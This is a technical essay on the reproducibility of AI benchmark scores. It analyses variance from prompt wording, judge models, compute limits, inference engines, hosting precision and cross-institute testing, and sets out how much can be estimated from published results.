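A confidence interval based on one judge and one prompt can become less reliable as the test grows. Messing had three judge models, each with five wordings of the instructions, score 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The average over all 15 combinations served as the true value. An ordinary 95% interval from one judge and one prompt would include that value about as often as intended with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. More matches narrow the interval around the result for that judge and prompt, which differs slightly from the true value.

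If the differences between the 15 combinations are roughly normal, 78% coverage implies a standard deviation between combinations of only about 1.4 points. With 20,000 matches, the same standard deviation would reduce coverage to about 37%. In single-laboratory animal experiments, using more animals likewise made the interval less likely to contain the average effect across laboratories.

Messing also compared the scores with the human votes, because an average over 15 combinations of judge and prompt can still be wrong. When the judges rated answers on a 1-to-5 scale, averaging over judges and prompts raised agreement with voters from 67.0% to 72.5%. When they chose between the two answers directly, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

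### Which wordings are exchangeable

The 2.7% figure for MMLU depends on Messing's decision to leave out the fifth prompt, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter and produced many unfinished replies. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. If the other components stayed the same, the prompt-related variance would then be about 84 times as large.

Exchangeable prompts can still produce different scores. Messing writes in the supplementary material that no variant may be systematically better than the others, but taken literally, that would leave no prompt variance to estimate. The condition is that nobody could predict which prompt would do better. The fifth prompt fails this condition because it asks a multiple-choice question without specifying the form of the answer, which makes the model more likely to write a long reply that may hit the length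 limit.

Researchers differ on which changes to a prompt's wording to allow. Kishore recommends fixing the marking scheme first, varying only irrelevant features such as the order of its descriptions, and having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before collecting data. Under Messing's rule, described earlier, the benchmark content inserted into the prompt must also stay the same. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, require only that the change leave the correct answer the same and keep the information needed to find it.

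These rules can conflict. Romanou and colleagues added typing errors to questions, split and merged words, and deleted minor words such as "of". A judge model flagged only five of 2,400 altered questions as having lost crucial information, and human annotators agreed with it 94% of the time on the examples they checked. The alterations preserve meaning by Romanou and colleagues' standard, but they are not prompt variants under Messing's rule because they change the benchmark's questions. They also fail the test of prediction, since one would expect typing errors to lower scores.

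Researchers who decide which prompts are equivalent after seeing the scores can remove any prompt that did badly, just as a biologist can discard a replicate that did not fit. Publishing the result with and without the excluded prompts, as Messing did, lets readers judge the exclusion.

With the fifth prompt left out, the 2.7% describes how much the score would vary if other careful evaluators reworded the instructions within the rule. It is too low as a forecast of what other teams will report, because some of them will make mistakes like the one in the fifth prompt. The 70% from all five prompts is a poor forecast too. The four sound prompts gave scores within 1.4 points of one another and the faulty one scored far lower, so a variance estimated from all five doesn't describe either kind of prompt. The Texas mice caused the same difficulty, and here too, finding the cause is more useful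 than estimating a variance. An evaluator can count how many responses broke off, which takes only a single run.

Who writes the variants also affects the result. Messing warns that a language model's paraphrases may resemble one another more than wordings by different researchers would, so the estimated prompt variance would be too small. Romanou and colleagues add that a language model may make questions easier by standardising their language.

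### Why estimates of the prompt's share disagree

Published estimates of the share of variance due to prompts range from almost zero to half. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) obtained both a high and a low estimate from the same responses in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They used ten prompts to ask 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, and ran each model with each prompt 100 times. An automated service scored the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the ideas.

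| Evaluation | What differed between prompts | Variance being divided | Share due to prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messing, AILuminate | Wording of the judges' instructions | Average safety score | Under 0.5% in general, plus 12.4% that differs by judge |
| Messing, MMLU | Wording of the instructions | Average accuracy | 2.7% |
| Romanou and colleagues | Typing errors, spacing, added symbols, personas, paraphrases | Single answers, right or wrong | Over 25% for commercial models, about half for most others |
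| Haase and colleagues, originality | Prompting strategies and minor changes | Single responses from 12 models | 36% |
| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | The same | Single responses from 12 models | 4% |

Part of the disagreement arises because some figures describe the variance of single answers and others describe the variance of the average score. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, so the variance of a single answer is 0.16, and half of that, 0.08, comes from answers that change with the prompt. If those changes are unrelated from one question to the next, the average score on 1,000 questions has a standard deviation between prompts of only √(0.08/1,000), or 0.9 points.

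Romanou and colleagues also ran each altered question only once, so an answer that would have changed even with the same prompt counts as an effect of the prompt. They call their figures an upper bound for this reason. The figures could be considerably too high, because in Messing's data on MMLU, run-to-run variation made up 20% of the variance of single answers, while the general effect of the prompt made up less than 1%. Run-to-run variation was probably smaller for the models that Romanou and colleagues ran at or near temperature zero.

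The highest figures, over half the variance, are for MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached similar competence on these benchmarks and now differ mainly in robustness. But they computed the variances separately for each model, so similarity between models can't raise the figures. On GPQA, guessing seems a likelier cause, since a model that doesn't know the answer may switch from B to C when anything in the question changes.

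The choice of prompts matters even more. In *Brittlebench*, the most damaging change to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points across six benchmarks, while the most damaging paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. The default setting for typing errors gives each word a 50% chance of containing one, a higher rate than most users produce. Paraphrases had little effect on most of the other models too, although GPT-5 lost 5.7 points.

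Five of the ten prompts that Haase and colleagues used are strategies meant to change the result, such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet. The other five are a plain baseline and four minor variations on it. Repeating the variance calculation with the published averages for these five alone reduces the prompt's share of the variance in originality from 36% to about 10%.

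Even that 10% comes largely from two variations that add a request, one for "inventive, unusual, or imaginative ideas" and the other for "inventive, surprising, or resourceful purposes". They averaged 3.63 and 3.59 for originality, against 3.49 for the baseline. The other two variations, a formatting rule and a prompt full of typing errors, averaged 3.51 and 3.48.

A factor can have a large effect and still account for a small share of the variance if another factor varies even more. The "most creative person" prompt cut the average number of ideas from 58 to 20, but prompts account for only 4% of the variance in that number, and Haase and colleagues call the effect of prompts negligible. The percentage is low because the models differ so widely, from about 11 ideas per response for Mistral Nemo to more than 150 for GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2. On a logarithmic scale, where a threefold drop counts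 equally for every model, the prompts' share would probably be larger.

The scoring method also changes the percentages. Messing had three judges assess the political leaning of the same kinds of responses in two ways. Judge-related terms made up 14.5% of the variance when the judges rated each response on a scale, and 49.7% when they compared responses in pairs. In the creativity study, a single automated service scored everything, so the study could not measure variation between judges.

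*You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reproduces four benchmarks, including MMLU, and reports that prompt design shifted accuracy by 5 to 9 points, in opposite directions depending on the type of task. Pooling such tasks would hide these differences and make the overall effect of the prompt look small.

For these reasons, a percentage from one study is a poor guide to another. An evaluator who wants to borrow a variance, as mouse researchers borrowed γ, should take its value in squared points from an evaluation with the same kind of task, prompts and scoring. Running a small pilot is safer than borrowing. Messing simulated a pilot by taking 30 of the 150 items and three of the five prompts in a larger study. The pilot correctly identified the largest source of variance, but for one scoring method it underestimated the variance of the average score by about a quarter.

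### A bias that all the judges share

Kishore built a flaw into the simulated judges. All three reward longer responses, and the human raters don't. The average over four prompts and three judges nevertheless passes the usual checks. Its generalizability coefficient is 0.93, its correlation with the average human rating is 0.88, and its mean differs from the human mean by almost nothing. (Kishore had raised the judges' scores by 0.20 points to make the means match.)

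The flaw appears only when Kishore subtracts the human rating of each response from the judges' rating and plots the difference against length. The difference rises by 0.23 points for each additional standard deviation of length, about ten words. A study using the judges' ratings would therefore overstate how strongly the appropriateness of requests is associated with anything that goes with longer writing, such as proficiency in English.

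Generalizability theory cannot detect this bias, because a response that every judge overrates under every prompt looks exactly like a good response. The bias is counted as part of the signal, V_r, which is 1.089 for the judges and 0.871 for the humans. The reward for length explains the gap. Adding 0.23 points per standard deviation of length to the human ratings increases their variance by 0.23², or 0.053. It adds another 2 × 0.23 × 0.38, or 0.175, because longer requests also tend to get higher human ratings (the correlation is 0.38, and the ratings have a standard deviation of about 1). The total is 0.871 + 0.053 + 0.175, or about 1.10.

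The bias therefore makes the judges look more reliable. If they had ignored length but otherwise made the same errors, the coefficient for one prompt and one judge would have been 0.871/(0.871 + 0.386), or 0.69 instead of 0.74. An error that every replicate shares went undetected in the formula for correlated replicates, but here it also raises the coefficient.

Real judges share biases too. In Messing's pilot study of paired comparisons, three judge models from different companies chose whichever response came second about 81% of the time, and one did so 92% of the time. Adding more judges of the same kind would not have averaged this out. Messing alternated the order of the responses and adjusted for position, which brought the rate down to 66%. Haase and colleagues found that longer ideas received higher originality scores, with a correlation of 0.35, though longer ideas may also be more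 original. After they adjusted for length, Gemini 3 Pro remained the highest-scoring model and a Qwen model rose to third.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* separates two questions: whether a score would hold for more items of the same kind, and whether it reflects the ability that the benchmark claims to measure. More items and tighter intervals help only with the first. To correct the judges' bias toward longer answers, Kishore suggests telling them to ignore length, calibrating them against a sample of human ratings, or controlling for length in the analysis, and then repeating all the checks. Comparing judges with people can reveal only the biases that someone thinks to test for, and it would have missed this one if the human raters had also rewarded length for its own sake.

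## Hardware, inference software and hosting providers as sites

In an AI evaluation, a computer executes the agent's commands and a program generates text from the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). A hosting company may operate both. Each of these resembles a laboratory in a biological trial, because its peculiarities are shared by everything an evaluator runs there. They are easier to inspect than laboratories, since an evaluator can often look up a memory limit or a default setting and change it, whereas biologists never established why the mouse colonies in Texas and Michigan differed.

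A model's score at site j therefore has two parts that vary between sites:

score at site j = μ + effect of known settings + u_j + error

The term u_j is the part of a laboratory's departure from the average that remains after accounting for the known settings. An analysis that omits the settings adds their effect to u_j, where it looks like random variation.

### Memory limits and other known causes

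Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, began with a mismatch between the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and those on the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks in Anthropic's runs were also failing because of infrastructure errors. The benchmark lists a recommended amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed it temporarily.

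Anthropic then ran one Claude model under the six settings mentioned earlier, from strict enforcement to no limit. The results for three of them were:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | (baseline) |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | about +2 points (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

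Tripling the allowance removed nearly two-thirds of the errors without a detectable change in the score. According to Anthropic, this is because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. When the allowance was raised further, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, so fewer interruptions can account for less than half of that gain.

Finding no detectable change up to three times the recommendation is weak evidence that nothing changed. If the p-value of 0.40 comes from comparing those two settings, a 2-point difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −3 to +7 points, which includes the full 6-point gain.

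Generous resources also change what the benchmark measures. In one task, which involves fitting a Bayesian network (a type of statistical model), some AI models start by installing a large collection of data-science software. Under a strict limit, the computer runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models program the mathematics themselves with Python's standard tools, which needs far less memory. A strict limit therefore favors economical solutions, while a generous one favors agents that can use whatever is available. Anthropic considers both worth testing, but a single score reported without the limit doesn't show which was measured. Extra resources helped all the Anthropic models it tried, but by different amounts, so the gap between two models could also depend on the limit.

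The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, which supplied the software bugs for the earlier ten-run study. Anthropic gave agents up to five times the baseline memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. Scores rose steadily with memory, but by only 1.54 points in all. If attempts varied as much as DeepSWE-preview's did, the standard error of that gain would be at least 0.8 points, so the evidence that extra memory raised scores is moderate.

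Treating such an effect as random site variation gives a poor forecast. Suppose an agent always scores 60% under a strict memory limit and 66% without one, and that five laboratories use each setting. The standard deviation between the ten laboratories is 3.2 points. The 95% prediction interval for an eleventh runs from about 55% to 71%, centered on 63%, a score that no laboratory would get. Anyone who knows which setting the eleventh laboratory uses can predict its score exactly.

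An evaluator can instead include the resource limit in the analysis, report results at each limit, or set a common one. Anthropic recommends specifying both the resources guaranteed to each task and a higher threshold at which the system stops the task. The benchmark's maintainers should choose the gap between them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. However, a small calibration experiment is so noisy that almost any gap would meet this standard. It would be safer to decide in advance how large a difference is tolerable and to keep collecting data until the confidence interval excludes anything larger. Anthropic would have needed five or six times as much data to confine the difference to within 2 points either way, even if the true difference were zero.

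The maintainers of Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's approach for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose settings that did not affect the scores, including an eight-hour time limit for every task. The leading models now rarely or never run out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes does. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers also removed 8 tasks and fixed 19. Under their new numbering system, any change in an agent's resources calls for running all the models again. Scores from different major versions are therefore not replicates of one another.

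Limits on the length of an answer can have a much larger effect. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave one model the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the test set of a benchmark called GSM8K and changed only the maximum number of tokens per answer:

| Maximum tokens | Answers cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
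| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

An evaluator can find this problem without a second site by counting how many answers hit the 256-token limit. Repeating the test with the same limit would only reproduce a score about 40 points too low.

Other differences between machines are closer to random variation. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because servers respond more slowly when busy, but the company has not measured this effect. Running the evaluation at several times of day and on several days would help average it out.

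### Inference engines

An inference engine is a program that loads a model's weights and generates text from them. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, counted 200 engines and identified 9,018 papers from leading conferences whose authors had run models on their own systems. Of the 2,257 papers without code, only 36% named the engine, so anyone repeating the rest would have to guess which engine was used.

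To measure the effect of that choice, they ran five models on four benchmarks with five engines and a sixth program as the reference. They used the same weights, prompts, chip and numerical format throughout, set the temperature to zero and sent one request at a time. The table gives GSM8K accuracy for three of the models and four of the engines.

| | Reference | llama.cpp | SGLang | LMDeploy | Ollama |
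|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 84.5% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 78.5% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 73.5% | 61.9% |
| Qwen's lead over Llama (points) | 6.6 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 16.5 |
| Llama's lead over DeepSeek (points) | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 11.0 | 12.4 |

The order of the five models matched the reference in 19 of the 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. However, the engines did not affect all models equally, as the last two rows of the table show. Ollama lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 16.6 points and Llama's by 9.9 but hardly changed Qwen's, so Qwen's lead over Llama more than doubled. This model-by-engine interaction is large, and it rarely changed the order mainly because the models were far apart. The one reversal involved two models only 2.5 points apart in the reference results for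 GPQA-Diamond, the set of science questions.

Repeated runs on a single engine would not have revealed the differences between engines. Pape and colleagues ran every configuration with twelve different seeds, and in most cases all twelve scores were identical. The DeepSeek model, for example, scored 61.87% on Ollama every time. In these cases, the correlation r in the formula for correlated replicates is 1, so the observed variance is zero however much the engines differ.

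Pape and colleagues traced the largest gaps to two default settings. Ollama adds an extra start-of-text marker to the prompt, even when the user asks it not to change the prompt, and LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. Ollama also applies a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. This makes it harder to write out a mathematical solution, which has to repeat the same numbers.

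Removing the marker raised the DeepSeek model's score on LMDeploy by 4.7 points, to exactly its score on llama.cpp and SGLang. For Llama on Ollama, correcting the two defaults separately added 8.3 and 1.7 points, which together match the gap from the reference. The marker default didn't affect the Qwen model because its prompt format doesn't use the marker. Two settings that anyone can change therefore account for most of the apparent interaction between models and engines.

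Smaller differences come from how the engines do the arithmetic. Some save and reuse parts of earlier calculations, which changes the order in which they add numbers and therefore the rounding. Turning this off raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA-Diamond score by 3.5 points on Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 on llama.cpp. LMDeploy can also choose arbitrarily between two equally likely tokens, whereas the reference program picks the one that comes first in its vocabulary. Changing LMDeploy to match lowered the same model's score by 3.5 points. None of these features consistently raised or lowered the models' scores.

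This remainder is a better candidate for random site variation, and Qwen3 4B shows it most clearly because neither default changed its scores noticeably. The standard deviation of its scores across the reference and the five engines was 1.7 points on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, but only 0.2 points on the 1,319 easier questions of GSM8K. This suggests that rounding changes the answers to scattered questions, much as a new random seed would. The effect of rounding on the score would then shrink as the benchmark grows, whereas a laboratory's deviation in a mouse trial does not shrink when the laboratory tests more mice.

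If rounding affects two models independently and each score has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the gap between the scores has a standard deviation of 2.4 points. That is enough to explain the single reversal without assuming that one engine works better for one of the models.

Rounding can also change when the engine stays the same. Verma changed only the component that calculates how tokens relate to one another, and the output text changed for 39% to 55% of prompts. Different text often leads to the same final answer, so the effect on scores is much smaller than these percentages.

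The chip seems to matter less than the software. When Pape and colleagues repeated their comparison on a different Nvidia chip, the largest gap between engines was 17.2 points. They tested one request at a time, so their results leave out the variation that arises when a busy server groups requests.

### Numerical precision and hosting providers

Computers store a model's weights with limited precision. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps two or three significant digits, while 8-bit formats such as FP8 keep about one. Using fewer digits saves memory and usually makes the model faster, so some hosts reduce the precision of a model's weights before offering it to customers. Precision also affects the rounding differences just described. According to Pape and colleagues, *Understanding and mitigating numerical sources of nondeterminism in LLM inference* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) traces varying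 results to the order of additions at limited precision.

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 commercial services that offer OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap of 9.5 points. (The paper's abstract gives the gap as 12.5 points, which does not match its table.) Accuracy on HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, ranged from 80.5% to 86.2%.

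Most of this variation has a known cause. Thirteen of the services used BF16, and the other six used FP8 or were faster versions sold under names such as "Turbo". On average, those six scored 9.0 points lower on AIME 2025 and 5.5 points lower on another set of mathematics problems. The published AIME 2025 figures leave little variation for other causes to explain. If every service scored between 41.5% and 51.0%, a 9.0-point gap between the group averages means that the BF16 average was at least 50.5% and the other was at most 42.0%. A customer choosing a host would therefore learn far more from the numerical format than from a standard deviation across all 19 services.

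However, the figures within each group agree almost too closely. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so chance alone would normally shift a single run's score by several points. For 13 services to agree this closely, each would need hundreds of runs, and the weekly tests Gao and colleagues describe don't seem to add up to that many. The direction of the effect is plausible, but another team needs to confirm its size and the close agreement within each group.

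Epoch AI found more varied causes when it ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, four times each. Some hosts rejected requests when too many arrived, and Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries. Others returned empty or unfinished answers, or enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. When Epoch AI reached Amazon's service through the intermediary OpenRouter, the instruction specifying how much reasoning to do was lost, so the model performed the same at all three levels of reasoning. Four runs through the same host would repeat most of these faults, so close agreement between the runs would not rule them out.

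Hosts also served the newer model GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Because of this interaction between host and model, an evaluator who uses an outside host to compare a new model with an old one in the week the new model is released may underestimate the new one, even if the test conditions appear identical. Epoch AI notes that hosts usually fix such faults over time, so a result from one month may not hold the next. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) includes the time of measurement in its definition of a hosted service. Its data cover speed, price, permitted length and errors, but not accuracy.

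The evaluator's own software can also be a known cause of score differences. According to Epoch AI, the company MiniMax reported that its model's score on a test of customer-service agents differed by 23 points depending on whether users accessed the model through MiniMax's own interface or a widely used standard one.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Government bodies that evaluate AI have come closest to running a multi-laboratory trial. They belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

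Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives results for each site. The US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K and on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer.

| Institute | GSM8K, before joint debugging | GSM8K, after | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
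| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The three institutes' scores on GSM8K initially differed by up to 6.5 points. After sharing their code and records, they traced the disagreement to how their software extracted the final answers and to limits on answer length. After the corrections, the standard deviation between institutes fell from 3.4 points to 0.9. The US and Singapore institutes had given the model the same eight worked examples, and their final scores were 0.2 points apart.

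The standard deviation before the corrections is a better guide to how much independent evaluators disagree, because other teams will not have the chance to compare records before they publish. The standard deviation after the corrections shows what remains once the sites have removed the causes they could find. Both estimates are rough because they come from only three sites. The 95% interval runs from about 1.8 to 21 points before the corrections and from about 0.5 to 5.5 points after them.

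The UK and US institutes published their GSM8K scores with margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points, which match the standard errors for generalized accuracy from one run on 1,319 questions. These margins are unsuitable for predicting another institute's score on the same questions because they include variation from the choice of questions and omit the differences in software between the institutes.

On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The US institute asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions. Its score was 9.4 points higher than the UK institute's. This gap combines the effect of the prompt with anything else that differed between the sites. The pilot tested only one model, so it cannot show whether the institutes would have agreed about which of two models was better.

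In the second exercise, the members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third and largest exercise, which tested agents. One half covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Singapore ran all the main tests, once for each combination of model and language. The other institutes mostly translated the tasks and judged the results in their own languages. Differences between institutes are therefore hard to separate from differences between languages.

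The Canadian and French chapters give pass rates of 57.1% and 60% for the same model in English, even though the two institutes worked from the same data. They may have treated unassessable responses differently.

The other half of the exercise was closer to an interlaboratory trial. The UK, the EU and Australia tested two models on 40 professional-level hacking challenges and 79 easier ones. All three first ran a baseline with the same settings, including a temperature of 0.7 and ten attempts at each task. Each institute then changed different settings, such as the temperature, the prompt or the available tools.

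The baseline could have shown how much results differ between three institutes following one protocol, but the main text gives results only by model, benchmark and setting. Seah and colleagues' statistical model has terms for these factors but not for the institute. This omission also affects their other conclusions. If one institute ran all the high-temperature tests and its system produced lower scores, the difference would look like an effect of temperature. Comparing each institute's tests with its own baseline would have avoided this.

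The analysis did find an interaction between model and temperature. Model E's success rate fell at higher temperatures, while Model F's did not. Seah and colleagues suggest a known cause, since Model F's settings also prevented it from choosing very unlikely tokens. (The report's key findings and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* swap the two models.)

The exercise also shows that a fault at one site can affect all ten attempts at a task. A search for error messages suggested that problems with the test computer had affected 40% of Model F's failed attempts on the easier challenges and 13% of Model E's. Both models failed one task on all ten attempts. In the example that Seah and colleagues examined, the agent could not download a file it needed, although the file opened in a web browser. An institute whose test computers had better internet access might have got a different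 result, but nobody could have inferred this from the ten failures alone.

As with memory limits, attempts that reached the token limit did not always fail because of it. Model E used all 2.5 million of its tokens on about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder challenges, but doubling the limit produced almost no additional successes.

NAAIMES published its first guidance on good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It advises evaluators always to score answers the same way, but to decide whether every model gets the same prompt and settings based on the purpose of the test, because a model may need its own prompt to perform at its best. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and it leaves tests of agents mainly to other documents. It also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations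 to demonstrate reproducibility.

In a collaborative trial like those chemists use to measure reproducibility, each institute would test at least two models on the same items, with several runs of each, and submit its results before seeing anyone else's. If all the institutes followed a detailed protocol, the trial would estimate how much their results still differ when the known settings are fixed. If each set up the test in its usual way, the trial would estimate the disagreement that readers of published scores face. If all ten members took part, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between institutes would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed value, a far narrower range than three sites can give.

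## What can be estimated from results already published

Until such a trial takes place, anyone estimating the reproducibility of an AI evaluation result must work from what its publisher released. That may be a single percentage or a file listing every attempt at every item.

### Four kinds of record

Suppose a model scores 72% in one run on 500 right-or-wrong items. The total variance per answer is 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20, so the score has a standard error of 2.0 points as an estimate of accuracy on similar items. One run can't show how much of that variance comes from differences between items and how much from variation between runs. If items succeed or fail independently within a run, the scores of repeated runs on the same items could therefore have a standard deviation anywhere from 0 to 2.0 points.

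Totals from several runs are enough for a rough estimate of the run-to-run share of variance, like the one already made for DeepSWE-preview. If five totals average 72% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, run-to-run variance is about 42% of the total variance, with a 95% interval from 15% to 100%.

A table with the result of every item on every run would typically be enough to estimate the share to within about 5 percentage points. Two such tables, for two models on the same items, also give the standard error of the gap between the models.

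| Record | What it identifies | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One score | Total variance per answer | The split between items and runs |
| Several run totals | A rough split between items and runs | Whether two models solve the same items |
| Item-by-run table | A precise split; the model-by-item interaction, if both models' tables are available | Effects of prompt, harness and host |
| Item-by-run table crossed with prompts, harnesses or hosts | Effects of those conditions and their interactions with models and items | Effects of anything that stayed the same throughout |

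### Conditions that never varied, or varied together

If a publisher tests every model in one harness, each score combines the model's general ability with whatever advantage that harness gives it. No calculation can separate the two, because moving 5 points from one to the other leaves every published score unchanged. A Bayesian analysis can include a term for the model-by-harness interaction, but its estimate of that term's variance will just reproduce the prior.

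Changing the harness along with the model can even hide which model is better. Suppose model A scores 70% in harness 1 and model B scores 66% in harness 2. Both of the following possibilities fit those two scores:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility 1: model A | 70% | 70% |
| Possibility 1: model B | 66% | 66% |
| Possibility 2: model A | 70% | 62% |
| Possibility 2: model B | 74% | 66% |

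Model A is better by 4 points in the first case and worse by 4 in the second. Running each model a thousand times in its own harness would not help.

Published comparisons often have this form. A table in R&D World (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPT-5.5 at 83.4% "with Codex CLI", OpenAI's own harness. *Benchmarks as Software* found that moving an OpenAI model from that harness to another lowered its score by up to 29.9 points on the same version of the benchmark. A gap of 0.9 points is therefore almost no evidence of which model is better.

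Readers can also use a crossed record to correct the analysis published with it. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 150 tasks that require calling the right software function with the right arguments. Each model ran ten times with the standard prompt and five times with each of four slightly altered prompts. The paper reports that changing the prompt produced standard deviations 11 to 58 times as large as rerunning did.

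Most of that ratio comes from mistakenly comparing standard deviations on different scales. The standard deviation for reruns measures differences between average scores on 150 tasks, while the one for prompts measures differences on single tasks, which makes it larger by a factor of about √150, or 12. The published figures for Llama 3.3 70B confirm this. Two of the prompts gave identical accuracy and a listed standard deviation of 0.0517, which is exactly what results if 2 of 750 paired answers differ, one in each direction.

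On a common scale, the ratios are about 4.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.9 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. For the last two, these prompt changes mattered about as much as rerunning the same prompt. Gemini also differed from the other two models in its provider and its use of extra reasoning, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate those influences.

### The variance of a difference between two models

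Suppose a second model scores 75% on the same 500 items, again in one run. As in the earlier two-model example, the standard error of the 3-point gap depends on how many items both models get right, and could range from 0.8 to 3.3 points.

Wang found that real models fall in a narrow part of that range. Wang compared every pair of models with reasonably close scores, using millions of question-level results, many from public leaderboards. On each benchmark, the variance of the difference on a single item was close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of either model. The standard error of the gap is therefore about the same as that of one model's score.

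If two models with accuracy near p succeeded on unrelated items, the difference between their scores on an item would have a variance of about 2p(1 − p). Real models tend to fail on the same items, which removes roughly half of that variance. Wang explains this by assuming that each item has a chance u of being solved by any model of that accuracy, and that these chances follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, which puts most of them near 0 or 1. If the two models then answer independently, the variance of the difference is the average of 2u(1 − u), which is exactly p(1 − p).

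For 72% against 75%, the rule gives a standard error of √(0.20/500), or 2.0 points. The 3-point gap is 1.5 standard errors, with a 95% interval from about −1 to +7 points. The rule implies that the second model solved about 58 items that the first missed, and the first solved about 43 that the second missed. A gap would need to be about 4 points to be significant at the 5% level.

The rule uses a variance taken from other studies, as the mouse researchers did with γ, and it doesn't always hold. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models scoring near chance are mostly guessing, so their successes are nearly unrelated and the variance is closer to 2p(1 − p). The rule can also fail for deterministic systems. Two outliers on SWE-bench Verified came from SWE-Fixer, which applied a fixed filter instead of generating new answers. All of Wang's data came from tests of correctness, so the rule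 may not hold for other kinds of score.

If each score were an average of five runs, the standard error would be between 0.9 and 2.0 points, depending on how much of the variance came from the runs. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the between-item standard error of a difference was typically less than half the run-to-run standard error. If it were exactly half, averaging five runs of each model would reduce the total standard error from 2.0 to 1.2 points, and the same 3-point gap would be 2.5 standard errors.

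The split of variance between runs and items is harder to infer from other published results than the total. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, most of the variance was between runs at a temperature of 0.8 and between items at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. A reader with only one run per model can estimate the total with Wang's rule, but needs the publisher's repeated runs to know how much averaging would help. The rule also assumes that neither model's prompt or harness changes.

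### What the Terminal-Bench intervals cover

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has an unusually complete record. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at its 89 tasks by 17 models in six harnesses. Leaderboard runs typically repeat each task five times, according to the AI Security Institute's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page. At five attempts per task, the data would cover about 50 of the 102 possible model-harness pairs.

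The leaderboard's published intervals reflect only the spread of repeated attempts at the same tasks. Readers can use them to judge whether the models would finish in the same order if someone reran those 89 tasks in the same harness. The intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none remain separate once Messing widens the intervals to cover other tasks and harnesses.

The harness term alone can explain that result. It gives a lead a standard deviation of about 5 points, so a 95% interval would extend almost 10 points either side of the lead even with unlimited tasks and runs. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper that introduced this version, reports that all the models scored below 65%, so sixteen gaps within that range average at most 4 points.

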